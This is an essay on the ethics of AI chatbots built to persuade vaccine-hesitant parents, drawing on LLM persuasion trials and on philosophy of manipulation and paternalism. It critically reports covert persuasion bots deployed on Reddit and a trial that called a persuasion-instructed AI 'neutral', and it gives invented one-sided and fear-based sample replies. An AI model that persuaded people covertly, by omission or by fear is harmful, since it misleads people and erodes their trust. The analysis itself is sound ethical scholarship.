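# Bioethical objections to AI persuasion of vaccine-hesitant people

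## How vaccine persuasion chatbots work and why they are disputed

A vaccine persuasion chatbot is a program that holds a written conversation with someone who doubts a vaccine and tries to change that person's mind. Current ones run on large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and generate a new reply to each message. In trials, they have raised people's stated willingness to vaccinate, at least for a short time. The ethical question is whether changing minds this way respects the people being persuaded, so even someone who thinks a vaccine is excellent can object to how a chatbot persuades a parent to accept it.

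### Vaccine hesitancy and the appeal of chatbots

Vaccine hesitancy means doubting, delaying or refusing an available vaccine. *Generative artificial intelligence can have a role in combating vaccine hesitancy*, a 2024 opinion article by Larson and Lin in the medical journal The BMJ, defines it more narrowly as a "state of indecision" before a person accepts or refuses. The difference has some ethical importance because an undecided person may welcome help in deciding, while a person who has refused has already decided.

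Hesitancy is one of several reasons why children miss vaccines. UNICEF (2026) estimated that 13.5 million children received no vaccine in their first year during 2025, and that global coverage was still one percentage point below its 2019 level. More than half of completely unvaccinated children live in fragile or conflict-affected places, according to a summary of the same figures in the trade publication Respiratory Therapy. A chatbot that argues about safety would do little for most of them. But according to the summary, coverage is falling in middle- and high-income countries because of hesitancy and shifting political commitment. Most of the interest in persuasion is in these countries.

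Chatbots appeal to health agencies because doubts about vaccines differ from one person to the next. Leaflets give everyone the same information, and doctors, who can address a parent's particular worry, are short of time. Larson and Lin, whose research group has received grants from the vaccine makers GSK and Merck for other work, expect language models to tailor messages to particular groups and their reasons for reluctance. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, makes the more modest case that chatbots could answer common questions at scale, so that families arrive better prepared to talk with a clinician.

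Vaccine chatbots are older than the language models that now power them. In a 2023 review, *Conversational AI and Vaccine Communication*, Passanante, Pertwee and colleagues found seven evaluations from before August 2022, covering six vaccine chatbots. Most of the chatbots were simple, several relied on fixed rules, and in two cases a hidden human operator typed the replies. With language models, researchers no longer need a script and can start a persuasion trial with a paragraph of instructions.

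Routine use lags well behind the experiments. In *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice*, Harrison and Evans (2026) screened 5,400 records for reports of AI in everyday public health work in high-income countries, excluding outbreaks, and ended up with eight, three of them about chatbots. So the ethical debate is mostly about what researchers have done with paid volunteers and what agencies might do.

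### An AI persuasion dialogue, step by step

The template for vaccine persuasion chatbots comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports on conversations between 2,190 Americans and GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. The system is called DebunkBot.

Each participant first described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. The model condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Software then added the theory, the person's reasons and the rating to the model's prompt before its first reply. Three rounds of conversation followed, lasting 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings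 and lists. The participant then rated the same sentence again. A control group talked with the model about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) reprints the one-paragraph instruction in full. It begins "Your goal is to very effectively persuade users to stop believing", followed by the theory in question, the person's belief score out of 100, and an explanation of the scale. The chatbot is also told to persuade the user "based on their own reasoning", to hold a conversation in which people can reflect on their beliefs and change them, and to use simple language.

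Both sides of the ethical argument can cite that paragraph. The researchers chose the conclusion in advance and did not ask the model to help the person work out whether the theory was true. They also did not ask it to be accurate, so whatever accuracy it showed came from its training. But they did ask it to engage with the person's own reasons, and they did not ask it to use fear, flattery or social pressure. The team hired a professional fact-checker, who rated 127 of 128 sampled claims as true and the other as misleading.

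The main result was a fall in belief of about 20 percent, which was still present two months later. Participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

Vaccine researchers adopted DebunkBot's method and much of its wording. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not, as far as the parents knew, received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes several cancers. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o to "very effectively persuade parents" to have the child vaccinated. About a week before the conversation, parents had rated how likely they were to vaccinate within a year, from 0 to 100, and how much each listed reason against it mattered to them. The researchers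 included the top-rated reason in the model's instructions but, unlike with DebunkBot, left out the likelihood rating. After at least three minutes of conversation, parents gave the likelihood rating again.

The researchers told the model to say in its opening message that parents have many different concerns about the vaccine, including some about the topic this parent had rated highest in the survey. The model thus presented the parent's own answer as a worry that other parents have. A screen shown beforehand said the conversation would cover topics from the earlier questions, so the parent had some warning.

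A larger American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, used the same basic design in October 2025. GPT-4 Turbo tried to persuade people to vaccinate sons and daughters against HPV. The 7,368 participants were divided among the persuasive chat, an official brochure and an unrelated chat, and they reported their intentions before and after.

DebunkBot targeted belief in conspiracy theories, which are factual claims that are either true or false. The HPV trials targeted parents' intention to vaccinate their children. Describing both in the same terms tends to hide this difference. A parent's intention depends on facts, but also on how the parent weighs a small risk now against a larger one decades away, and on whom the parent trusts. An argument that justifies using a chatbot to correct factual errors therefore does not automatically justify using one to steer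 decisions.

### Answering, persuading openly and persuading covertly

People use "vaccine chatbot" for at least three different things, and an objection to one may have no force against another.

Some chatbots only answer questions and have no instruction to persuade, but their answers still depend on somebody's choice of sources. California's health department offered one for COVID-19 vaccines. According to Government Technology, users scanned a code or sent a text, then chose from a menu in English or Spanish covering appointments, safety and current recommendations. America.gov, which the White House launched on 29 September 2026 with a promise of "simple answers only from official government sources", is much broader. Gounder (2026) points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies under Robert F. Kennedy Jr.,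 the health secretary, who said on the day of the launch that AI could free Americans from "medical tyranny".

Other chatbots are instructed to persuade, and their users know this. Passanante and colleagues distinguish between supplying facts so that users can make their own choice and pressing for vaccination. One of the older systems in their review identified a user's concern about COVID-19 vaccines and replied with a counterargument. Another followed a protocol for continuing to recommend vaccination when a parent resisted.

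A third kind of chatbot persuades covertly. Wardle and colleagues cite a notorious case on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Researchers deployed language-model chatbots there without permission and against the forum's rules. The experiment was not specifically about vaccines, but someone could use the same technique on a parents' forum. Costello and colleagues themselves suggest that AI-run social media accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories. This persuasion would also be covert unless the accounts were labeled as AI.

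Persuasion can be partly open and partly covert, because a chatbot can disclose that it is a machine without disclosing that it aims to persuade. In the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the introductory screen told parents that they would talk with an AI. It gave the purpose as seeing "how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics" and asked them to remember that AI is "neutral and nonjudgmental". It did not tell them that the model had been instructed to persuade them, and the word "neutral" suggested otherwise. Researchers often have a legitimate scientific reason to hide a trial's hypothesis, which is to keep participants from simply giving the answer the researchers want. A health agency that showed the same screen to the public would not have that reason.

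The distinction between uses is also unclear when a chatbot that responds only to questions is meant to raise vaccination rates. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, 2025) reports a trial in Chinese schools in which parents could consult a language-model chatbot on demand for two weeks. Parents chose when and what to ask, but the researchers judged the chatbot by whether it improved vaccination.

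### The terms of the dispute

Five terms recur in the arguments. Philosophers contest most of them, so these are working meanings.

- Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving a person relevant facts and sound reasons. A nurse tells a father who worries about side effects how often serious ones occur and where the figure comes from.
- Manipulation is influence that bypasses or counters a person's reasoning, or that leads the person into a mistake; its exact definition is disputed. A chatbot invents a story about a local girl who died of cervical cancer in order to frighten a mother into booking.
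- A nudge is a change in how options appear that steers a choice without removing any option or adding significant costs. A clinic books every eligible child for a vaccination and lets parents cancel with one text message.
- Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide by their own values, with adequate understanding and without control by others. A woman reads about flu and the flu vaccine, understands both, and makes the choice that fits what she cares about.
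- Paternalism is interfering with people or steering them for their own good without their agreement. A doctor keeps quiet about a vaccine's unpleasant but harmless side effects so that an anxious adult patient will accept the protection.

The term "paternalistic" fits childhood vaccines awkwardly. When a chatbot steers a parent towards vaccination, the benefit goes mainly to the child, and also to people the child might have infected. Anyone who calls this paternalistic towards the parent has to explain whose good is at stake.

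### Three objections and a defence

The manipulation objection is that the model selects arguments for their likely effect on a particular person rather than for what that person needs to know. The autonomy objection is that the person reaches a decision somebody else chose beforehand, under pressure from a chatbot that can produce more facts than they can. The paternalism objection is that an agency or research team decides what is good for people who never asked to be persuaded, then uses a machine to change their minds.

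The main defence is that the chatbot gives people evidence they can inspect and reject. Defenders see a persuasive dialogue as an ordinary argument with an unusually well-informed and patient opponent, and they think treating adults as able to handle an argument shows respect. Costello and colleagues offer some support for this view. They analysed the conversations and found that factual argument was central to each one, and they read the lasting change in belief as a sign that participants had thought seriously about what they were told.

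That defence is good up to a point, but it depends on facts about particular chatbots. People can inspect the evidence only if they have the time and means to check it, and true statements can still mislead by omission. The freedom to reject an argument also includes the freedom to leave the conversation, which paid participants in the HPV trial had only in part because the survey did not let them continue until three minutes had passed.

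Hardly anyone has worked out these arguments specifically for vaccine chatbots. Passanante and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing studies did not deal adequately with ethics. In 2026, Wardle and colleagues were still calling for a shared ethical framework and an independent board to advise on which topics researchers should try to persuade people about. The developed philosophical positions come from older work on nudges and on how doctors and health campaigns communicate, and from newer work on persuasive AI, much of it about politics. Applying them to a vaccine chatbot is an inference, and some will fit poorly. For example, an objection to booking vaccination appointments by default, which steers people without giving them reasons, may not apply to a chatbot that gives them hundreds of words of reasons.

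## Philosophical arguments over manipulation

Using a chatbot to answer a worried parent with facts and arguments seems acceptable under the standard view in bioethics. That view, which Blumenthal-Barby (2012) describes and then revises in *Between Reason and Coercion*, divides influence into rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Coercion uses threats that a person cannot resist, and manipulation covers everything between threats and argument. The standard view holds that coercion is almost never acceptable, while rational persuasion always is, provided the persuader believes the reasons to be true, because giving people reasons treats them as able to weigh them. A few philosophers disagree, including George Tsai, who thinks even rational persuasion can be paternalistic. Most of the debate is over what counts as rational persuasion.

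### Influence that bypasses or counters reason

Blumenthal-Barby, writing about medicine and health policy before chatbots of this kind existed, thinks the word "manipulation" is too broad. By the standard definition, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture is manipulating the students. She prefers "nonargumentative influence" and divides it into two types. Reason-bypassing influence works around a person's reasoning, often unnoticed, as when a surgeon quotes survival rates instead of death rates so that a patient will agree to an operation. Reason-countering influence works through emotion, desire or social pressure, and people usually notice it. In one of her examples, a boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers, and an employee feels pressured to get the shot. She puts leaving out information in a separate category.

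She does not think these labels settle whether an influence is wrong. She asks whether it blocks or burdens the person's options, whether the person knows about it and how it works, and whether they would object if they did. She also asks what people can reasonably expect from whoever is influencing them. Shoppers expect a store to draw their eye to the expensive goods, but patients expect their doctor to be open with them. By extension, a parent using a health agency's chatbot would probably expect openness closer to the doctor's.

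### The quarrel over presumptive consultations

Doctors and ethicists have already argued about a vaccine nudge that consists of little more than the clinician's opening sentence. In a "presumptive" consultation the clinician announces the vaccines ("Well, we have to do some shots"), while in a "participatory" one the clinician asks about them ("What do you want to do about shots?"). In *The Architecture of Provider-Parent Vaccine Discussions at Health Supervision Visits*, Opel, Heritage and Taylor (2013) analysed 111 videotaped discussions in the Seattle area, half of them with vaccine-hesitant parents. They found that 26 percent of parents resisted after a presumptive opening, compared with 83 percent after a participatory one. Half of the clinicians who met resistance persisted, with remarks such as "He really needs these shots", and 9 of the 19 parents in those discussions then agreed.

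The recordings do not show that the opening caused the difference. Clinicians were much more likely to ask instead of announce when parents were hesitant, and they may already have known that some of these parents were reluctant. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for hesitancy, but the estimate was very imprecise. The researchers also counted parents' questions and concerns as resistance, including "What are the side effects?", so the lower resistance figure may partly mean that fewer parents asked anything.

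Later work complicated the practical case. Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015) re-examined the same visits in *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance* and found that presumptive openings were associated with more acceptance but lower ratings of the visit. Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial in 24 clinics in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*. Clinicians in half the clinics learned to open by announcing the vaccines and, if a parent resisted, to switch to motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons for change. Among 937 children whose parents held negative views of vaccines, the training made no significant overall difference to how long they went without vaccines that were due. It raised the odds that a child would get every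 vaccine on time in Washington State but not in Colorado. The trial tested the two techniques together, so it does not show what the opening does alone, but it makes the nudge harder to defend simply on the grounds that it works.

Opel and a co-author had defended making vaccination the default. According to HCPLive, a medical news site, they argued that many parents find the decision complicated and emotional, and find it easier to accept what a trusted doctor recommends. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* (Williamson and Glaab, 2018) recounts the reply from Julie Leask, an Australian researcher, and several colleagues. They objected that the 2013 study had misrepresented participatory decision-making, and warned that the presumptive style could produce mere "acquiescence" and, by damaging trust, reduce vaccination. Leask had already helped to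 write *Communicating with parents about vaccination* (2012), a guide that advises clinicians not to take a parent's attendance as consent.

Williamson and Glaab use Blumenthal-Barby's questions to make their own argument. Some hesitant parents would not mind being steered, but others would object strongly, so a clinic cannot use the technique on everyone without wronging some of them. Hesitancy is also often a lack of trust, which makes the technique an especially poor choice for these parents, who might resent it if they discovered it.

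Diego Hijano of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital takes the opposite view in a comment that Sandman (2026), a writer on risk communication, posted on his website. Hijano thinks shared decision-making has already happened if a clinician recommends the vaccine presumptively, shares the official information sheet, listens, and answers concerns honestly. That seems right about the conversation he describes, but in the 2013 recordings, 62 percent of discussions included no invitation to ask questions and 45 percent included no rationale for the vaccines.

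The philosopher Neil Levy questions the debate's assumption that nudges influence people without giving them reasons. He argues that a default can work as an implied recommendation, which people are often reasonable to give weight to. A parent who hears "We have to do some shots" learns that a trained person regards vaccination as the normal thing to do, which is some evidence that it is sensible. Levy's argument is about nudges in general, and I expect it supports a family doctor's use of them more than a chatbot's.

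The value of an implied recommendation depends on its source. Parents can judge a doctor they have known for years, but they may have no idea who wrote a chatbot's instructions. They also cannot easily question an unstated reason.

### Process harm in AI persuasion

A persuasive chatbot states most of its reasons, but it can mix them with flattery, pressure or omission in the same paragraph. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers definitions meant for such mixtures. The team, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, wrote about AI in general, not vaccines specifically.

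One set of definitions covers AI output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Such output is rationally persuasive if it works by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, so both avoid the hard question of whether a model can have intentions.

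The team then separates process harm, which lies in how the influence works, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. Manipulation involves process harm even when it ends well, so a chatbot that frightens a father into accepting a good vaccine still wrongs him. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can end badly, for instance if a chatbot honestly recommends a vaccine but has no information about the child's allergy to an ingredient.

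El-Sayed and colleagues list six mechanisms of AI persuasion and rank them by risk of process harm, though they admit the ranking is inexact. The examples in the table are invented.

| Mechanism | Example in a vaccine conversation | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | The chatbot claims to be a nurse | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | It exaggerates a danger to frighten a parent | Higher |
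| Anthropomorphism (human-likeness) | It uses a human name and talks about its feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | It praises the parent and claims to share the worry | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | It mentions benefits and leaves out side effects | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | It answers the concern the parent raised | Lower |

Personalisation comes last because fitting an argument to a person does not in itself impair that person's judgement. The team considers it part of arguing well, since someone with a history of burnout should hear the reasons for rest that apply to them. It is dangerous because it makes other mechanisms more effective, such as when a system identifies an anxious person and then uses fear to persuade them.

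Rapport carries some inherent risk because it makes people more receptive to good and bad arguments alike. An AI's friendly manner can also mislead people by suggesting emotions or bonds, which the team holds these systems do not have. Human-likeness does harm to the extent that it leads users to believe they are dealing with a human.

El-Sayed and colleagues class cherry-picking as alteration of the choice environment, because selective facts draw attention away from others that may be more important. This leaves a gap in their definitions, since a reply made up entirely of relevant, true facts seems to count as rational persuasion but can also be cherry-picked. They accept that real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation, but they do not say how much a speaker may leave out before one becomes the other.

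### Brown's case against "sneaky" persuasion

Brown (2025), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, centres her argument on that kind of selection, though she does not discuss AI. She argues that persuasion is directional, meaning that the persuader wants a particular belief or action and selects reasons that will produce it. The selection distorts the picture that the total evidence would give, even if every reason is genuine.

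Brown contrasts this with information provision, in which the communicator gives what they take to be an accurate and balanced picture. They still have to choose what to include, but they base that choice on what the recipient would find relevant, given the recipient's values. Information provision can include a recommendation, so Brown is not asking health agencies to hide their views.

She objects mainly to persuasion that passes for information. She borrows an example from the philosopher Robin McKenna, in which a doctor spends a long time on the virtues of assistive technologies and very little on their drawbacks. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has included whatever is relevant, so the patient will conclude that the drawbacks hardly matter. A health leaflet's neutral tone and scientific language encourage readers to make the same assumption. If its writers leave out whatever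 might discourage people, they exploit the trust that makes communication possible and risk losing it.

The chatbots in the trials fit part of this description. DebunkBot was instructed to "very effectively persuade", which on its face means steering people toward a chosen view, and parents in the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues read beforehand that AI is "neutral". Whether the replies also distorted the evidence depends on what they left out, and checking the accuracy of each claim would not reveal omissions.

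Several writers accept persuasion in health communication. According to Brown, Rossi and Yudell allow it as long as it does not coerce or control people, and Faden allows it as long as it does not undermine their understanding. Oxman and colleagues require that its advantages outweigh its disadvantages and that well-informed people would agree with the justification. David Shaw and Bernice Elger, writing about doctors, go further and argue that persuasion is an essential part of good medical practice and need not be paternalistic.

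Brown answers that such defences tend to define persuasion as giving reasons without manipulation, so they approve of something narrower than what health agencies do. This is a fair reply to Rossi and Yudell, but less so to Faden, whom Brown credits with recognising that persuasion is directional. A one-sided message that leaves a parent with a false impression would also fail Faden's test. The test from Oxman and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because some well-informed parents might accept a one-sided message during a measles outbreak.

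Brown thinks emergencies or large harms to third parties might justify persuasion. Her doubts are strongest where a message concerns the recipient's own health. Since childhood vaccination mainly protects the child and others, her argument is weaker against a chatbot promoting measles vaccination than against a leaflet about diet, though the chatbot could still damage trust.

### How true numbers can mislead

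One of Brown's examples shows how a message can distort without containing anything false. A leaflet describes a drug as cutting the risk of heart attack by 25 percent and carrying a 0.1 percent risk of liver injury. It gives the benefit as a relative risk, a proportion of the person's prior risk, but the harm as an absolute risk, a share of everyone who takes the drug.

We need the starting risk to compare the benefit with the harm, and the leaflet does not give it. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 people like the reader would have a heart attack over the period. A 25 percent cut reduces this to 3 in 1,000, so the drug prevents one heart attack per 1,000 people, or 0.1 percent. It also causes one liver injury per 1,000 people. The benefit and the harm are therefore equally likely, although the benefit looked 250 times as large. With a starting risk of 40 in 1,000, the same drug would prevent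 ten heart attacks for each liver injury. The reader would still need to know how serious each outcome is.

Blumenthal-Barby describes a similar case, in which a doctor wants a patient at high risk of breast cancer to take the preventive drug tamoxifen. The doctor tells the patient how her risk compares with most women's, knowing that relative figures are more persuasive. Blumenthal-Barby thinks the doctor fails to support the patient's autonomy and may violate it.

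People discussing vaccines can easily compare relative figures with absolute ones, because efficacy figures are relative reductions in risk, while people usually state rare side effects as absolute risks. Converting everything to absolute figures helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, since a child's absolute risk of measles may be low this year only because most other children have had the vaccine.

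### Three answers to one question

Suppose a mother asks a chatbot whether the HPV vaccine is safe for her 12-year-old daughter, because she has read that girls faint after it. Here is an invented reply that aims at balance:

> Some girls do faint. It can happen to teenagers after any injection, so clinics usually ask them to sit for 15 minutes. A sore arm is common, and some get a headache or mild fever. Severe allergic reactions are very rare, at a few per million doses. The vaccine protects against the infections that cause most cervical cancers. Most infections clear up without treatment, so most unvaccinated girls would never get this cancer, but doctors can't tell in advance who will. They recommend the vaccine at this age because it works best before any exposure.

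This reply is rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions, if it persuades at all. It is personalised, since it begins by discussing fainting, but in a way they consider harmless. Brown could accept it as providing information, even though it ends with a recommendation. It includes a fact that weakens the case for vaccination, which a system built only to persuade might leave out.

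A second reply is one-sided but true:

> It's good that you're checking. Researchers have studied this vaccine for many years and across hundreds of millions of doses, and its safety record is excellent. It can prevent around 90 percent of the cancers caused by HPV. It works best before any exposure to the virus, so 12 is an ideal age. Vaccinating her now could protect her for decades.

El-Sayed and colleagues would find relevant facts in the reply, but also cherry-picking, so they would place it at intermediate risk. On Brown's account, it is clearly sneaky persuasion. The mother asked about fainting, and the chatbot gave her a reassuring summary that never mentions it but sounds like a full answer. She may conclude that the story was false. If her daughter then faints at the clinic, the mother will have reason to distrust everything else the chatbot told her.

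The last reply relies on fear:

> Picture your daughter at 35, with small children, hearing that she has cervical cancer. Thousands of women die of it every year. You could have prevented it with a simple vaccine. Every month you wait is another month without protection. Could you forgive yourself?

El-Sayed and colleagues would place this reply among manipulative strategies, near the top of their ranking, because it stirs up fear and guilt. In Blumenthal-Barby's terms, it is reason-countering. Brown would also call it manipulative, and she criticises quoting a total number of deaths from which readers can't work out their own risk. But the reply is obviously not a balanced answer, so her complaint about sneakiness applies less to it than to the polite reply before it.

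The two accounts therefore emphasize different failures. A developer who screened a chatbot's output for threats, appeals to guilt and false claims would catch the frightening reply but miss the one-sided one. To catch the one-sided reply, someone would have to compare each answer with what the parent needed to know.

### Whether disclosing the aim is enough

A developer could try to answer Brown's objection by having the chatbot say at the start that its purpose is to persuade parents to vaccinate. Brown's own argument partly supports this. She says campaigns that openly shame smokers are at least transparent about their aims, and that buyers expect a used-car salesman to dwell on a car's good points. People who know they are hearing one side can be on their guard and look elsewhere for the other side.

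She thinks such expectations reduce the wrong without necessarily removing it. Communicators should err on the side of balance when people's expectations are unclear, because misleading someone who expects candour is worse than being candid with someone who expects a sales pitch. One sentence of disclosure may not settle what a parent expects over several rounds of calm, detailed, scientific-sounding text. Blumenthal-Barby sets a more demanding test by asking whether the person knows how the influence works. A mother who reads "This chatbot is designed to encourage vaccination" does not learn from it that the chatbot may leave out the risk of fainting.

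Disclosure might also drive away the people whom an agency most wants to reach. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) note in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?* that some patients may avoid care altogether if they expect pressure to accept a treatment. They propose letting patients choose how a language model talks with them, from giving plain information to arguing for an option. Their proposal concerns medical decisions in general, and they warn that such systems could still manipulate people unintentionally. A parent who chose the argumentative style to discuss vaccines would have agreed to be argued with, and a notice on a screen cannot obtain that agreement.

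A parent who has been told that a chatbot is trying to persuade them has not agreed to an incomplete answer. Disclosure can keep the persuasion from being covert, but a parent who asks about side effects still needs to hear the facts the chatbot left out.

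## Philosophical arguments over autonomy and paternalism

A chatbot that corrects a parent's false belief may make that parent freer. This argument is useful to defenders of AI persuasion because critics usually appeal to autonomy themselves. It assumes that people can't act on their own values if they are badly wrong about what they are doing.

### False beliefs and two parents

In a 2024 essay on companies that pass chatbots off as people, Marchegiani describes two tests for which false beliefs matter to autonomy. The first, which she traces to the philosophers Suzy Killmister, Jonathan Pugh and Alfred Mele, is whether the belief breaks the link between what someone does and what they intend. A traveller who boards a Cambridge train thinking it goes to Oxford fails to do what they meant to do. If the train does go to Oxford, a mistake about where it goes next makes no difference. The second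 test, from Montgomery, a 2015 British court ruling on medical consent, is whether a reasonable person in that position would take the information into account. Marchegiani assumes that false beliefs undermine autonomy, though she notes that some critics, including Michael McKenna, disagree.

None of this work is about vaccine chatbots, but both tests apply easily to a hypothetical parent. Nadia refuses the HPV vaccine for her daughter because she mistakenly believes it causes infertility, and she wants her daughter to be able to have children. Refusing doesn't protect her daughter's fertility, and it raises her risk of cervical cancer, the treatment for which can destroy fertility. Nadia is therefore working against her own aim. If a chatbot shows her the evidence and she sees the mistake, it has helped her pursue a goal she already had.

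The defence has limits even here. If the chatbot leaves Nadia thinking that the vaccine has no side effects, it has replaced one false belief with another. The correction also has to address the belief that drives her decision. If she would refuse anyway for some other reason, correcting the infertility story is irrelevant to her choice, like telling the Oxford traveller where the train goes next.

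Paul, another invented parent, accepts the published figures on both cancer and side effects, so he has no false belief to correct. But he would feel far worse about a harm he caused by consenting than about one he failed to prevent, and he gives that difference a lot of weight. A chatbot could still argue with him, perhaps by asking whether he reasons the same way about seat belts, which occasionally injure people. That may be a good argument, but it aims to change how he weighs these harms, so it can't be justified as correcting a false belief.

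*When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* distinguishes influence on how people appreciate the evidence from influence on the decision itself. In one example, Betty comes to take medical evidence seriously for a poor reason, but then consents for health reasons that she understands correctly. In another, someone influences Alan's decision directly, which introduces biases that would not otherwise have affected it. A chatbot can help Nadia by influencing only how she appreciates the evidence. Paul already accepts the evidence, so an instruction to persuade him can only be aimed at his decision.

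Distrust is harder to classify because it isn't always an error. A parent may reject official figures because she wrongly believes that officials hid deaths, which evidence could correct. Or she may discount what an agency says because she has seen it make serious mistakes, in which case more facts from that agency are unlikely to help. Someone who wants a second source after reading America.gov, the US government chatbot whose health answers cite agencies under a long-standing critic of vaccines, is making a sensible judgement about reliability.

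The same tests apply to what parents believe about the chatbot. Marchegiani cites a sales experiment in which purchases fell by 80 percent when customers knew they were dealing with a machine, so its identity mattered to them. Parents in the HPV trial by Sehgal and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI, but they had read that AI is "neutral" when the researchers had instructed this one to persuade them. A reasonable parent deciding how far to trust the answers would want to know about that instruction. Anyone who defends persuasion as a cure for false beliefs has to object to telling these parents that AI is neutral.

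### Tsai's argument about giving reasons

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even an accurate correction can be disrespectful. Most philosophers who write about paternalism disagree. Fleisje (2023), in *Paternalistic persuasion*, illustrates their view with an example from Seana Shiffrin. A man asks an acquaintance to help him build some shelves, but she thinks he should practise doing it himself. She puts her judgement in place of his if she refuses without explanation, but treats him as able to weigh her reasons if she tells him what they are.

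Tsai thinks giving reasons can carry the same insult. On his account, which Fleisje quotes, giving reasons is paternalistic when the speaker acts out of both concern and distrust, conveys that the other person can't find or weigh the reasons well enough, and deprives them of a chance to think independently. Timing matters a great deal. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, imagine a woman who has just learned she is pregnant and has not decided what to do. An acquaintance, unasked, gives her excellent arguments for one option. Even if every argument is sound, the woman has lost the chance to work out her own view first.

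Tsai was writing about friends and spouses, so applying his account to a vaccine chatbot is an inference. His point about independent thinking applies best, because a chatbot's long, confident replies arrive seconds after a parent voices a doubt, before the parent has had time to develop it. But after the chat, parents often have weeks or months to think before a vaccine is due. Distrust is harder to assess because a model may have no attitude towards anyone, so we have to look at the agency that wrote its instructions. Tsai's concern would apply if the agency chose persuasion because it had concluded that hesitant parents would misuse a balanced answer, but not if it did so because leaflets don't answer people's questions.

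Fleisje doubts that this account suits medicine. Doctors usually do know more than their patients, so it is no insult for them to think so, and patients often need help with the reasoning. This reply is good in Nadia's case but weaker in Paul's, because medical training does not make anyone an expert on how a father should weigh harms he causes against harms he allows.

Galley's (2026) dissertation on moral persuasion, *The Ethics of Persuasion*, starts from the premise that offering people reasons is an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. By extension, an agency that treated hesitant parents as impossible to reason with would also disrespect them. Tsai can accept this, since he claims only that giving reasons is sometimes paternalistic.

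Tsai's complaint is much weaker when the parent starts the conversation. Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but thinks such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. A mother who types "give me the best case for this vaccine" gets what she asked for. But a parent who opens a chat may be willing to hear much less than the chatbot is set up to say. If she types "how common is fainting?", she has asked for less, and a campaign for vaccination goes beyond her question. A father who taps a link in a text message from his child's school has agreed to little more than looking at it.

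### Epistemic paternalism

Bondy (2024), replying to Tsai, argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. He means, roughly, that it interferes with someone's inquiry for their own epistemic benefit, such as more accurate beliefs. Some philosophers defend such interference. Alvin Goldman, who named epistemic paternalism in 1991, pointed to rules of evidence that keep some true information from juries because jurors would probably give it too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later argued that people can't rely on themselves to correct their biases, partly because they tend to think they have few.

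A developer could use this to defend a chatbot that leaves fainting out of its answer about the HPV vaccine. If parents overrate vivid stories, they might judge the overall risk more accurately without hearing this one. But a parent alone with a chatbot lacks the protections of a jury trial, where the rules of evidence are public and each side has a lawyer who can object to how the judge applies them.

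In *Fighting falsity*, Aird (2025) argues that censorship and removing people from platforms, both forms of epistemic paternalism, might work but that nobody can use them safely. Arguing against anti-vaccine claims can also go badly, he warns, and bystanders who watch a poor exchange may lose knowledge they had before. A chatbot has an advantage here because a private conversation has no bystanders unless someone shares it.

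### Children and other people's children

Most of these arguments concern people deciding for themselves, but parents of young children are deciding on the child's behalf. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) point out in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that parents can observe and interpret a child's needs but lack the first-person knowledge that gives adult patients clear authority over their own care. In Britain, parents have the primary authority to decide for a child who lacks capacity, but doctors must act in the child's best interests and the courts settle disputes. Parents' authority over a child's care is therefore more limited than their authority over their own bodies.

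Refusing a vaccine can also expose other people to disease. Cholbi (2016) discusses John Stuart Mill's principle that people may interfere with someone's liberty only to prevent harm to others. How far this principle applies depends on the vaccine. Measles vaccination protects babies who are too young for their own dose, and HPV vaccination protects future sexual partners. Tetanus does not spread between people, so the tetanus vaccine protects only the child who receives it. An agency that tries to persuade parents in order to protect other people's babies in the same waiting room is not paternalistic towards the parents, because it isn't acting for the parents' good.

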